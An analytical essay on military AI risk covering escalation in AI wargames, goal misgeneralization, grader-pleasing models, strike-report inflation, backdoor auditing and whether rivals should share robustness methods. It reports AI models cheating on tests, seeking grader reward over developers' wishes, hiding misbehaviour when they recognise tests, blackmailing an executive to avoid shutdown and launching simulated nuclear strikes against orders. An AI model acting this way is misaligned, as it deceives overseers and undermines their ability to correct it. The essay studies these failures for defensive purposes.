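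The set-up favoured launching a nuclear strike. The prompt did not mention civilians, a strike guaranteed victory, and Touchent framed the decision as a board-game move because several models refuse to answer direct questions about nuclear use. The results are therefore poor evidence of how often a model would recommend a strike in a real crisis, though they are better evidence that a test in one language may not predict a model's advice in another.

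### How realistic are the simulations?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games show how models behave but reveal little about how people would. They suggest that the models escalate because of the texts they learn from. The published literature on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, and governments trying to deter enemies exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while more cautious discussions tend to stay private.

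League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect the rules of the games instead. In their own wargame, two nuclear-armed AI players in a border dispute avoided war, and avoided it again after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move instead of choosing from a menu, so the goal may not be the only reason their results differ from Payne's.

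If they are right, this is only partly reassuring, because an army at war would give its AI adviser a goal, and it would matter a lot whether that goal was to win the dispute or to end it without a nuclear war.

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the nuclear benchmark. The models could not ask for more information or message the other side privately, and the researchers had no answers from human experts for comparison. People also escalate in games. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent*, an American wargame in 1983 ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, and the shock helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on an Arctic wargame, found that an AI adversary could behave too rationally and underrepresent leaders' psychology and political volatility.

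The simulations cannot show how likely AI is to cause a war, but they give an army reason to distrust any single test of a model's restraint, because changing the deadline, goal or language, or simply repeating the test, may change the result. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes further and argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It also cites a 2025 study in which models disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes, which raises the separate problem of AI systems with the wrong goals.

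### Seven responses to a drone attack

At the Atlantic Council's workshop on military AI, invited experts imagined a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and considered seven possible responses. Kunertova reports how they ranked them:

| Participants' view | Responses |
|---|---|
| Immediate choice, often together | Diplomacy, electronic warfare |
| Next choice | Conventional strikes, cyberattacks, directed-energy weapons such as lasers |
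| Useful in the medium term | Economic sanctions |
| Least likely and most escalatory | A nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics |

The participants thought that escalation would depend on the target, the physical damage and whether anyone died, and that using AI would not in itself make the attack more escalatory. If they are right, a detector that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier could help to widen a war.

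They thought AI could still increase the risk of accidental escalation, because it speeds up events and its failures are hard to distinguish from enemy interference. Hardening can reduce this risk. A drone that keeps its course under jamming is less likely to stray across a border and appear to be attacking a neutral country.

Kunertova recommends that NATO agree in advance on what would trigger a response and delegate authority to act when time is short. This would reduce the risk of paralysis, but it could also remove a pause in which somebody might notice a false alarm. Based on the ranking, one compromise would be to let local commanders jam incoming drones on their own authority but leave the decision to strike another country's territory to political leaders.

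### What law, command and politics have to add

The law of war requires armies to distinguish civilians from armed forces and to take precautions to protect them, whatever the enemy does. An army can build these duties into its requirements for a detector. If the contract allowed false alarms on no more than 2% of civilian vehicles, the detector in the invented example could flag at most 40 of the 2,000. Engineers would then need a way to find hidden vehicles without lowering the threshold that far.

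Commanders have to decide who may change the threshold for identifying a target. If operators can lower it to find more targets, the decision falls to people the army may judge by how many they find. A commander who answers for civilian deaths has more reason to ask for confirmation from a second sensor before lowering it. Commanders can also order repeated tests of an AI adviser with different deadlines, goals and languages, even if no enemy would want to exploit what the tests reveal.

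Politicians have to fund investigators and insist that their findings be published, because neither helps an army much in battle. They can also make agreements with rivals to reduce the risk of accidental war, as EFF recommended in 2018.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. That promise does not necessarily cover the advice leaders receive before they decide. A leader who chooses from options that a model drafted has kept the promise, even if the model left out the most cautious option.

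## Would an enemy expose an AI system that has learned the wrong goal?

An enemy has reason to expose a wrong goal only if the enemy can create a situation where that goal makes the system fight badly. If the goal leads the system to mislead its own commanders, the enemy does better to keep quiet. The system may be highly skilled in both cases, so hardening it against deceptive inputs may not help.

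### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an AI agent to play it through reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat actions that earn rewards. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

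The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still moved competently through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Running right and getting the coin had always earned the same points, so the rewards did not favour either goal, and running right was apparently easier to learn. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system does badly in new conditions because it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one.

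To test what the agent had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it ran through and kept going right. Yet the part of the program that estimates future points gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. A developer who had inspected only those estimates would have expected the agent to stop there.

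A brittle agent would have got stuck or run into an enemy. In a small grid maze, Langosco and colleagues measured the difference between this kind of failure and pursuing the wrong goal. They calculated the probability that a path came from an agent heading for some goal rather than from a program with no goal. It was above 99.9% whether the path led to the right place or the wrong one, but only about 7% when the program had got lost.

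An ordinary test score can hide a wrong goal. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a player running right often hits the coin by accident. The 3.63-point difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The fix was easy once the researchers knew what was wrong. Putting the coin in random places in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in mazes. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner learned to go there, and it kept relying on location until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area.

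Developers of a new system may not know what to vary. Brown and Young (2026) offer a partial guide in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They studied more than 100 training sequences, tested the agents in over 250 new environments, and found that salient features drive what an agent pursues. This fits one of the 2021 experiments, in which an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

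### A wrong goal that an enemy can use

Suppose an army trains an attack drone in simulation to destroy the command vehicle in a convoy. The designers always put that vehicle last, and the drone learns to attack whatever comes last. The enemy puts an empty lorry at the back of each convoy. The drone finds the convoy, avoids the defences and destroys the lorry.

The drone's perception model may have labelled every vehicle correctly. The error is in what the drone does with the labels, so it would make the same choice even if the perception model had higher robust accuracy.

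The argument from enemy deception covers this flaw because the flaw meets all four conditions. The enemy gains from exploiting it, the enemy can arrange its own convoys to do so, the army wastes drones, and video shows which vehicle each drone hit. The army can then vary the order of the vehicles in training.

But the enemy chooses when to reveal the flaw. Suppose the lorries would save 20 command vehicles a week, and the army would take two weeks to notice and retrain its drones. Using the trick at once would save 40 vehicles. Saving it for a major offensive, when 200 command vehicles will be exposed in one day, could save all 200. The enemy can expect to save more vehicles by waiting if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the flaw will still be there when the offensive starts.

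The army might find the flaw by accident before the enemy uses it. CNAS argues in *Off Target* that war is especially likely to expose wrong goals that testing missed, because friction, deception and rapid change create situations unlike those in training. If one convoy happens to travel in a different order, for example, a careful analyst could spot the problem.

### Models that side with their grader

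A language model can learn a subtler wrong goal, which is to get high scores from the automated grader that marks its answers during reinforcement learning. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, a model with this goal behaves exactly like one that tries to do what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They made two copies of a model and trained each further on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that aimed only to follow its developers' wishes would become more honest after training on documents that said the leadership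 prefers honesty.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from two stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

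The late version followed the grader's supposed preference even when the conflict with what its developers wanted appeared in its written reasoning. The difference between the copies is more informative than either copy's rate alone, because the documents also seem to have made the models more honest in general, just by mentioning honesty so often.

These versions lacked the safety training that a released model gets, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in products. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this goal.

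Cheating, at least, is widespread among AI models. CNAS (2026) reported in July that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found cheating in at least one in six successful completions of its hardest tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute found that every leading model it tested cheated or tried to. Training a model to cheat also seems to strengthen the wrong goal. When Højmark and colleagues tested one of OpenAI's open models, its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

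### Why a habit spreads when nobody rewards it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Related work borrows from evolutionary biology. A habit can spread in training if answers that show it earn more reward, much as a trait spreads in a population if those who have it leave more offspring.

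Suppose a model exaggerates its certainty in 20 answers out of 100. The grader rewards 70% of the exaggerated answers and 50% of the others, because confident answers look better. The rewarded answers then include 14 exaggerated ones and 40 others, so 26% are exaggerated. If the model's next answers have the same mix, and this happens ten times, about 88% of its answers will be exaggerated, even though the developers never asked for exaggeration.

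Real training is messier, but researchers have used the same logic to make successful predictions. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked 15 patterns of activity inside a model as it learned to solve maths problems. The reward depended only on correct answers, yet an equation from evolutionary biology accurately described how the patterns changed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that developers could better predict how behaviours change by combining how common each behaviour was at the start with how much reward it earned. A related equation, fitted to a single training run, predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79.

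If developers can predict that a habit will spread, they can change the reward so that the habit loses points. The Beam developers accurately predicted how such changes would suppress misbehaviour. But developers have to know about the habit, and the grader has to be able to detect it.

More varied training, which fixed CoinRun, may make this harder. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Running right is rewarded only in levels with the coin on the right, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in every task. An army that varies its simulations to remove crude wrong goals might therefore encourage a more general one. The evidence is still mostly theoretical.

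### A wrong goal that shows only to the owners

Models that seek good marks may learn to make their work look better than it is. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares an advanced form of this to building a Potemkin village, a false front put up to impress visitors. CNAS describes a simple case in which people watching through a camera rewarded a robot arm for grasping an object. The arm learned to position itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

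A military version might involve a system that reports what air strikes have destroyed. Suppose officers graded its reports during training and gave higher marks to clear claims of success than to reports of unclear evidence. The system learns to write the kind of reports officers prefer. After 100 strikes on an enemy force of 200 vehicles, it reports 75 destroyed, but the true number is 50. The commander expects to face 125 vehicles but meets 150.

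The enemy knows how many vehicles it has lost, and may guess from the commander's overconfidence that the reports are wrong. It has good reason to stay silent, because exposing the failure would help the army fix it. The enemy gains from the failure, which satisfies one of the four conditions, but doesn't need to do anything to cause it. The commander who loses the battle may blame poor intelligence or bad luck rather than the AI system.

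The army can find this flaw without the enemy's help, for example by sending drones to inspect 20 of the struck vehicles, chosen at random. If half the vehicles had survived, the drones would find ten destroyed on average. They would find ten or fewer only about 0.6% of the time if the reports were accurate. The army should choose the sample after the system has filed its reports, because a system that has learned to pursue high scores may report accurately only on the strikes it predicts will be checked.

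### What CNAS expects from military AI

CNAS argues that trust will soon limit the use of military AI more than capability does. Armed forces now restrict what most systems can see and do. But an analysis system is more useful with more data, and a planning system is more useful when connected to the command network. As models improve, commanders will therefore be under pressure to relax these restrictions. Relaxing them is safe only if commanders have good reason to think the system pursues the goals they gave it.

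The paper also explains why a wrong goal can be worse than unreliability. An unreliable logistics program makes scattered mistakes, some of which it may later correct, while a misaligned one keeps erring in the same direction, so its errors add up. The misaligned program may also resist attempts to correct it.

Military use also makes the training problem harder. Developers of commercial models try to make them honest and harmless, but armed forces want a system that keeps secrets, deceives an enemy and helps apply force. The model must do these things when someone with authority asks, and only then. A system trained to write convincing false radio messages to mislead the enemy must still tell its own headquarters the truth.

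CNAS acknowledges that researchers have barely studied whether military settings change how often models misbehave. Most of its evidence comes from commercial models, often in contrived tests. In one, Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's email, and leading models regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Critics called the scenario unrealistic, and the worst behaviour has so far appeared in experiments rather than real use.

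The paper argues that competition between AI companies is unlikely to solve the problem. Reliable models sell better, but a company can't easily justify moving scarce researchers and computing power away from this year's product to prevent a future failure that outsiders can't easily assess. CNAS therefore wants the government to fund alignment research and buy from at least two independent developers, so that one flawed model doesn't affect every system.

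### Real and forged recall orders

An army needs its drones to ignore forged recall orders and obey real ones. The enemy will mainly test the first requirement. It gains whenever a drone turns back unnecessarily, so it will send forgeries. If a drone ignores a real recall, the enemy usually suffers the strike, so it has no reason to provoke that failure.

Training against forgeries can therefore create a wrong goal. Suppose 980 of the 1,000 recall orders in a drone's training are forged. A drone that ignores every recall order is right 98% of the time. It may have learned to ignore all recalls instead of only forged ones, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the right. It would still get a perfect score on a test with only forged orders.

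Authentication largely solves this problem as long as messages get through. Each real order carries a code that only someone with the army's secret key can produce, and a serial number that prevents the enemy from reusing a recorded order. Separate software can check the code and disarm the warhead, so obeying the order doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Authentication fails if the enemy steals the key.

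Authentication can't help when jamming blocks every message. Silence could mean that nobody has recalled the drone, or that somebody has and the order never arrived. The designers have to decide in advance what the drone will do when it hears nothing.

Suppose an army flies 1,000 drone missions, the enemy jams 300 of them, and commanders try to recall 2% of missions, whether or not they are jammed. If the drones continue when jammed, they will carry out six strikes that commanders tried to stop. If they turn back instead, they will avoid those six strikes but abandon 294 missions that commanders wanted completed. Turning back is the better rule only if an unwanted strike does more than 49 times as much harm as an abandoned mission.

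More jamming doesn't change that ratio, though drones that turn back give the enemy a stronger reason to jam. The ratio does change with how often commanders issue recalls. During ceasefire talks they might recall a quarter of missions, and turning back would then be the better rule if an unwanted strike did more than three times as much harm as a needless return. A sensible army would set the rule for each mission, and turn drones back more readily near a border or when a truce is likely.

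Researchers have also worked on making AI agents accept orders to stop. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) discusses a proposal to train agents to have preferences only between plans of the same length. Such an agent might prefer one ten-minute plan to another, but it would have no preference between a ten-minute plan and a five-minute one, so it should have no reason to resist an early shutdown. But it might accept a forged order just as readily, so the army would still need to authenticate orders.

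### Could defences against an enemy find wrong goals too?

Much of the work armies do to protect AI from an enemy may also reveal wrong goals that no enemy would expose. CNAS points out that a model an enemy has tampered with may behave much like one that learned the wrong goal in training, and that many of the same tools can detect both. An army looking for backdoors has to search for hidden behaviour, so it may also find some that nobody planted.

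Automated auditors make such searches cheaper. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to question other models and uncover behaviours that the researchers had planted in those models' instructions. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and almost never flagged harmless models. It also worked on models that had acquired their hidden behaviour through training.

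The project also ran into the problem it was meant to address. In two earlier attempts, the auditors learned to earn reward by inventing alarming findings or announcing conclusions they had not established. The researchers did better when a judge compared pairs of investigations and half the training cases were harmless models. This was possible because the behaviours were planted, so the researchers knew the right answer. Nobody knows the right answer in advance when a military model has picked up a goal by accident. Rosu and Wang also cite a finding that the auditing systems now in use largely fail against models trained to resist them.

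Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could in principle reveal a goal that never shows in tests. Results so far are mixed. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a game in which the hidden leader of one team wins by lying about its team. Every model lied at least once. In the models they examined internally, most features that software had labelled as related to deception stayed inactive during the lies, and turning such features down didn't stop the lying.

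In a second test, unlabelled patterns of activity did separate answers that carried out insider trades from refusals. But the most distinctive patterns concerned securities and trade orders, so the separation may have reflected trading rather than dishonesty. The samples were also small, with as few as two games for some models.

Red teams may also be misled because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time in some evaluations that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more. A model that recognises tests can hide a wrong goal from testers, as a backdoor can, but without relying on an enemy's signal.

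These tools will therefore find some wrong goals, but armies can't count on this if they use the tools only to imitate an enemy. A red team that plays the enemy will try jamming, decoys and planted instructions, but it has no reason to check whether a damage report is honest. CNAS recommends an exercise in which the red team plays the model instead. The team gets the access the model would have, such as to email or computer code, and tries to do harm without setting off the safeguards.

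A few officers could take over the strike reports from the system for a week and secretly inflate the number of vehicles destroyed. If nobody at headquarters noticed, the army would know its checks were too weak, without having to work out what goal the model had learned.

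## Do rivals gain by sharing what they know about robustness?

An army usually loses by explaining how it makes its AI hard to deceive, but it and its rivals can all gain from sharing ways to prevent accidents. Some knowledge serves both purposes, so an army has to decide case by case what to publish, what to tell a rival privately and what to hide.

### Why robustness is a competitive good

A competitive good is worth more to its owner when rivals have less of it. Adversarial robustness is one, because a detector that recognises decoys makes the enemy's decoys nearly useless. If the owner explains the method to the enemy, the enemy can harden its own detectors, so the owner's decoys stop working too. The enemy can also search the method for flaws, as Tramèr and colleagues did with 13 published defences.

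Other failures, such as a false alarm in a nuclear warning system, hurt both sides, so each state is safer if its rival's system works.

### The sharing game

Suppose two states, East and West, have each discovered a different way to harden target detectors, and each must decide whether to tell the other. Disclosing a method gives the other state a military advantage worth 5 points, and the discloser loses 5 points. Disclosure also prevents some accidents, such as strikes on neutral ships, which is worth 1 point to each state.

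Suppose instead they have discovered ways to prevent false alarms in warning systems. Disclosing one transfers an advantage of only 1 point, and the resulting drop in accidents is worth 4 points to each state. The table gives East's score first and West's second.

| Who shares | Hardening methods | Accident prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only East | −4, 6 | 3, 5 |
| Only West | 6, −4 | 5, 3 |
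| Both | 2, 2 | 8, 8 |

East does better by withholding its hardening methods, whether or not West shares its own. It scores 6 instead of 2 if West shares, and 0 instead of −4 if West doesn't. West is in the same position, so neither shares, although both would be better off if both did. But East does better by sharing what it knows about accident prevention, even if West gives nothing in return.

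When one side shares what it knows, its score changes by the common benefit minus the advantage it gives its rival. The change is 1 − 5 = −4 for hardening and 4 − 1 = 3 for accident prevention.

If the states expect many exchanges of hardening methods, each might share for fear of losing the later ones. A state that withholds once gains 4 points but loses 2 in every later exchange, so withholding brings no net gain if there is always at least a two-in-three chance of another exchange. But this works only if each state can tell when the other has kept back a method, which is hard to detect.

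Whether sharing robustness methods prevents accidents depends on how the rival responds. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that sharing safety methods ("seatbelts and brakes") could help Chinese organisations move faster on AI. If a new method halves a warning system's false alarms per day of use, but the rival then uses the system three times as much, its false alarms will rise by 50%.

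### Four risks and four research areas

Which kinds of AI safety research could rivals work on together? Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identified four risks of such cooperation:

- It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It could improve a rival's capabilities relative to one's own.
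- It could expose sensitive information, such as details of a country's digital infrastructure.
- It could give a rival the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then considered four research areas.

| Area | Example | One concern |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security |
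| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States could promote standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A rival could use it to develop harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Testing how well a model can hack | A rival could use the test to guide its own development of that ability |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against cooperation in the two harder areas. Verification mostly confirms claims already made, and protocols mostly record what all parties already know. States can also limit what verification reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew over each other's territory with sensors whose resolution they had agreed in advance.

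Work on robustness falls into all four areas, though hardening is not itself one of them. A standard way to write a threat model would be a protocol, red teaming is a form of evaluation, and a shared library of attacks would be infrastructure. A proof that a model withstands every change within a limit would be verification, though Bucknall and colleagues call such methods "severely underdeveloped" for language models and complex agents.

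A new hardening method itself fits none of these areas well. Sharing one also risks improving a rival's capabilities, because a detector that resists deception makes a weapon more effective.

### What can an army afford to disclose?

An army loses little by discussing general training methods, since researchers have already published many of them. It loses much more by revealing which methods and data it used for a particular weapon, because an enemy can use that information to build a closer copy of the weapon's model and practise deceiving it.

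Test protocols are also fairly safe to share. An army can explain how it writes threat models, records a red team's effort and decides when test results are too old to rely on. A rival that adopts these methods may field fewer systems that fail by accident. The list of attacks the red team tried is more sensitive, because a rival could use it to work out which attacks nobody tried.

Specific weaknesses are the most dangerous to disclose. An army that reveals a flaw in its own detector invites attacks until it has fixed every copy, and one that tells a rival about a flaw in the rival's detector gives up a way to attack it. Flaws that could start a war are an exception. If West learns that East's warning software mistakes a certain kind of satellite launch for a missile, West has a strong reason to tell East. But doing so may reveal that West has been spying on the software, and East may suspect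 a trick.

Incident reports can help both sides if they leave out technical details. If a fault sends a drone across a border, a quick message that nobody intended this may prevent retaliation without explaining the fault. The message could still be a lie. Kunertova expects adversaries to excuse AI-enabled attacks as an "accident" or "loss of control", and argues that NATO should not move its red lines in response. A state that expects to have a real accident to report one day has some reason not to lie about one now, because it will need to be believed.

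The United States and China have begun to set up such a system. In September 2026 they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that they also plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. Both plans fit the judgement that protocols are a relatively easy place to start.

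The channel's practical value is still uncertain. By 17 November, no public statement had specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. It is also unclear whether a stray military drone would count as an AI incident.

### Open research and shared weaknesses

Governments have less to decide than the sharing game suggests, because researchers publish most work on robustness openly. An army can keep its data and models secret, but not methods that have already been published. American and Chinese researchers also collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner on American AI safety papers, though Americans still write most of their papers without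 foreign co-authors.

Rivals may also rediscover a secret method. RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers will probably find most of what American researchers do, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. Rediscovery reduces the advantage lost through disclosure and the common benefit gained from it in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which choice is better. Suppose a detector will be in service for five years, and West would find East's hardening method on its own after one year. Disclosing the method now would then affect only the first year, so East would give away a fifth of the advantage and bring about a fifth of the common benefit.

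A secret attack can also endanger the side that discovers it, since attacks designed for one model often work on others. Suppose East finds a paint pattern that hides trucks from both West's drones and East's own. East can secretly retrain its drones before using the paint, so it doesn't need to warn West. But once East uses the paint, West can photograph and copy it to hide its own trucks from any drones East hasn't yet retrained.

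The case for disclosure is stronger when both sides use the same public data or software and a third party could exploit a flaw in it. Experts consulted for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw room for cooperation on shared vulnerabilities such as those in cybersecurity.

Rivals could also agree not to create such flaws. Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, warns that a backdoor planted in a widely used model could expose civilian systems, and that other attackers might find it. He recommends exploring mutual restraint on the most destabilising attacks on machine learning. Unlike sharing, restraint doesn't require either side to reveal its defences. But poisoning is hard to detect, so each side would struggle to confirm that the other had kept its word.

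### What nuclear locks can teach

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

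The United States did not do the same for everyone. According to RAND, American officials feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness, raising the overall risk. A lack of earlier contact between experts also hindered cooperation with Pakistan and China.

A nuclear lock prevents unauthorised use without making the warhead more powerful, whereas hardening makes an AI weapon more effective. The separate software described earlier, which authenticates recall orders and disarms a drone's warhead, is more like the lock. A state could explain the principle behind this software to a rival without revealing how the drone finds its targets.

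Such software relies on cryptography, which is unusually easy to share. A good cipher should stay secure even when an enemy knows exactly how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Countries have therefore developed international standards together while keeping their own implementations private, a precedent that Bucknall and colleagues mention.

Knowing how a model has been hardened still makes it easier to attack. Hoffman quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who compared machine-learning security to the cryptography of the 1990s, when researchers regularly broke new defences soon after publication. In 2019 Carlini made a more pessimistic comparison, to the cryptography of the 1920s. If the field matures as cryptography did, armies will lose much less by publishing their methods.

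Personal contacts like those that helped with nuclear locks are now weak between the United States and China. The two countries jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing about ten years ago. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, says strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts still talk, and they met at the centre in July 2026.

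### Open research or deliberate ambiguity?

In 2018, EFF predicted that armed forces would be tempted to classify research on robustness and predictability and to race each other to develop reliable systems. It urged them to resist, because open research reduces the chance of catastrophes on all sides. It argued that in peacetime the United States would not want Russia to deploy autonomous weapons that react unexpectedly to situations missing from their training data.

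This is a strong argument for sharing research on natural robustness, since the example involves no deception. It is weaker for adversarial robustness, and it assumes peacetime. In a war, American commanders might welcome failures in Russian weapons if they didn't harm civilians or widen the war. Research on the two kinds of robustness overlaps, because training on more varied conditions may also make some deceptions harder.

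Under the heading "Deter by ambiguity", Kunertova argues that NATO should appear resilient but hide the internal design of its most sensitive AI systems, so that adversaries cannot estimate what an attack would really require of them. NATO should also warn that deliberate interference could have serious consequences, without saying exactly what would trigger a response.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. A university can publish a general way to make models more predictable while an army hides the design of its planning system. The recommendations do conflict when an army's own researchers discover a better method, because publishing it would improve both the rival's safety and its weapons.

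### What concealment does to a rival's estimate

Hiding how a defence works is different from hiding how strong it is. In the earlier example of an enemy who chooses whether to attack, an attack lowered the unhardened system's score by 85 points, from 95 to 10, and the hardened system's by 28, from 88 to 60. If the enemy can't tell which system it faces and thinks each is equally likely, it expects an attack to lower the score by 56.5 points on average.

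| System | Enemy's knowledge | Score if the enemy needs a 30-point drop | Score if the enemy needs a 60-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened | Knows | 88 | 88 |
| Hardened | Unsure | 60 | 88 |
| Unhardened | Knows | 10 | 10 |
| Unhardened | Unsure | 10 | 95 |

The enemy's uncertainty about whether a system is hardened never helps the hardened system here, and it lowers that system's score by 28 points when an attack takes so few resources that the enemy tries one anyway. With a 30-point threshold, the enemy holds back only if it is more than 96% sure that the system is hardened. Uncertainty mainly protects the weak system, and only when attacks take a lot of resources.

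An army with robust AI wants to prove that the AI is robust without revealing its methods. A public demonstration won't persuade a rival who suspects that the army chose easy attacks. Bucknall and colleagues suggest research on audits whose results outsiders could verify, and mention early work on test environments that keep test data private. Such tools might eventually let an army prove a test score without handing over the model, but they would not prove that the model could withstand an attack missing from the test.

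When both sides hide their strength, each has a reason to spy. Hoffman compares the contest to poker, in which the best move depends on the opponent's cards. A state may break into a rival's network to learn which attacks to defend against. The rival can't tell whether the intruder wanted that information or was preparing an attack, and may not know whether the intruder found a fatal flaw. In a crisis, the rival may assume that the intruder was preparing an attack and had found such a flaw.

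Keeping attacks secret may also create pressure to strike early. An attack designed for one version of a model can stop working when the rival retrains it. If the chance of this is 20% each month, the attack has a 26% chance of still working after six months. A government that expects war soon may decide to use the attack while it still works. Hoffman describes this as part of a deliberately pessimistic scenario for cyber conflict, meant more to warn about incentives than to forecast events.

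Rivals can also overestimate each other. In a scenario called "Minority report", Kunertova imagines that AI gives nobody a decisive military advantage, but exaggerated claims make governments afraid of falling behind. They rush autonomous prototypes into use before finishing safety evaluations, and nuclear powers interpret routine exercises as cover for a first strike. Secrecy would make the exaggerated claims hard to disprove, because a government that knew its rival's AI was ordinary could not easily show how it knew.

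Underestimating a rival may be just as dangerous. A government might start a war because it wrongly expects decoys and jamming to blind the other side's AI.
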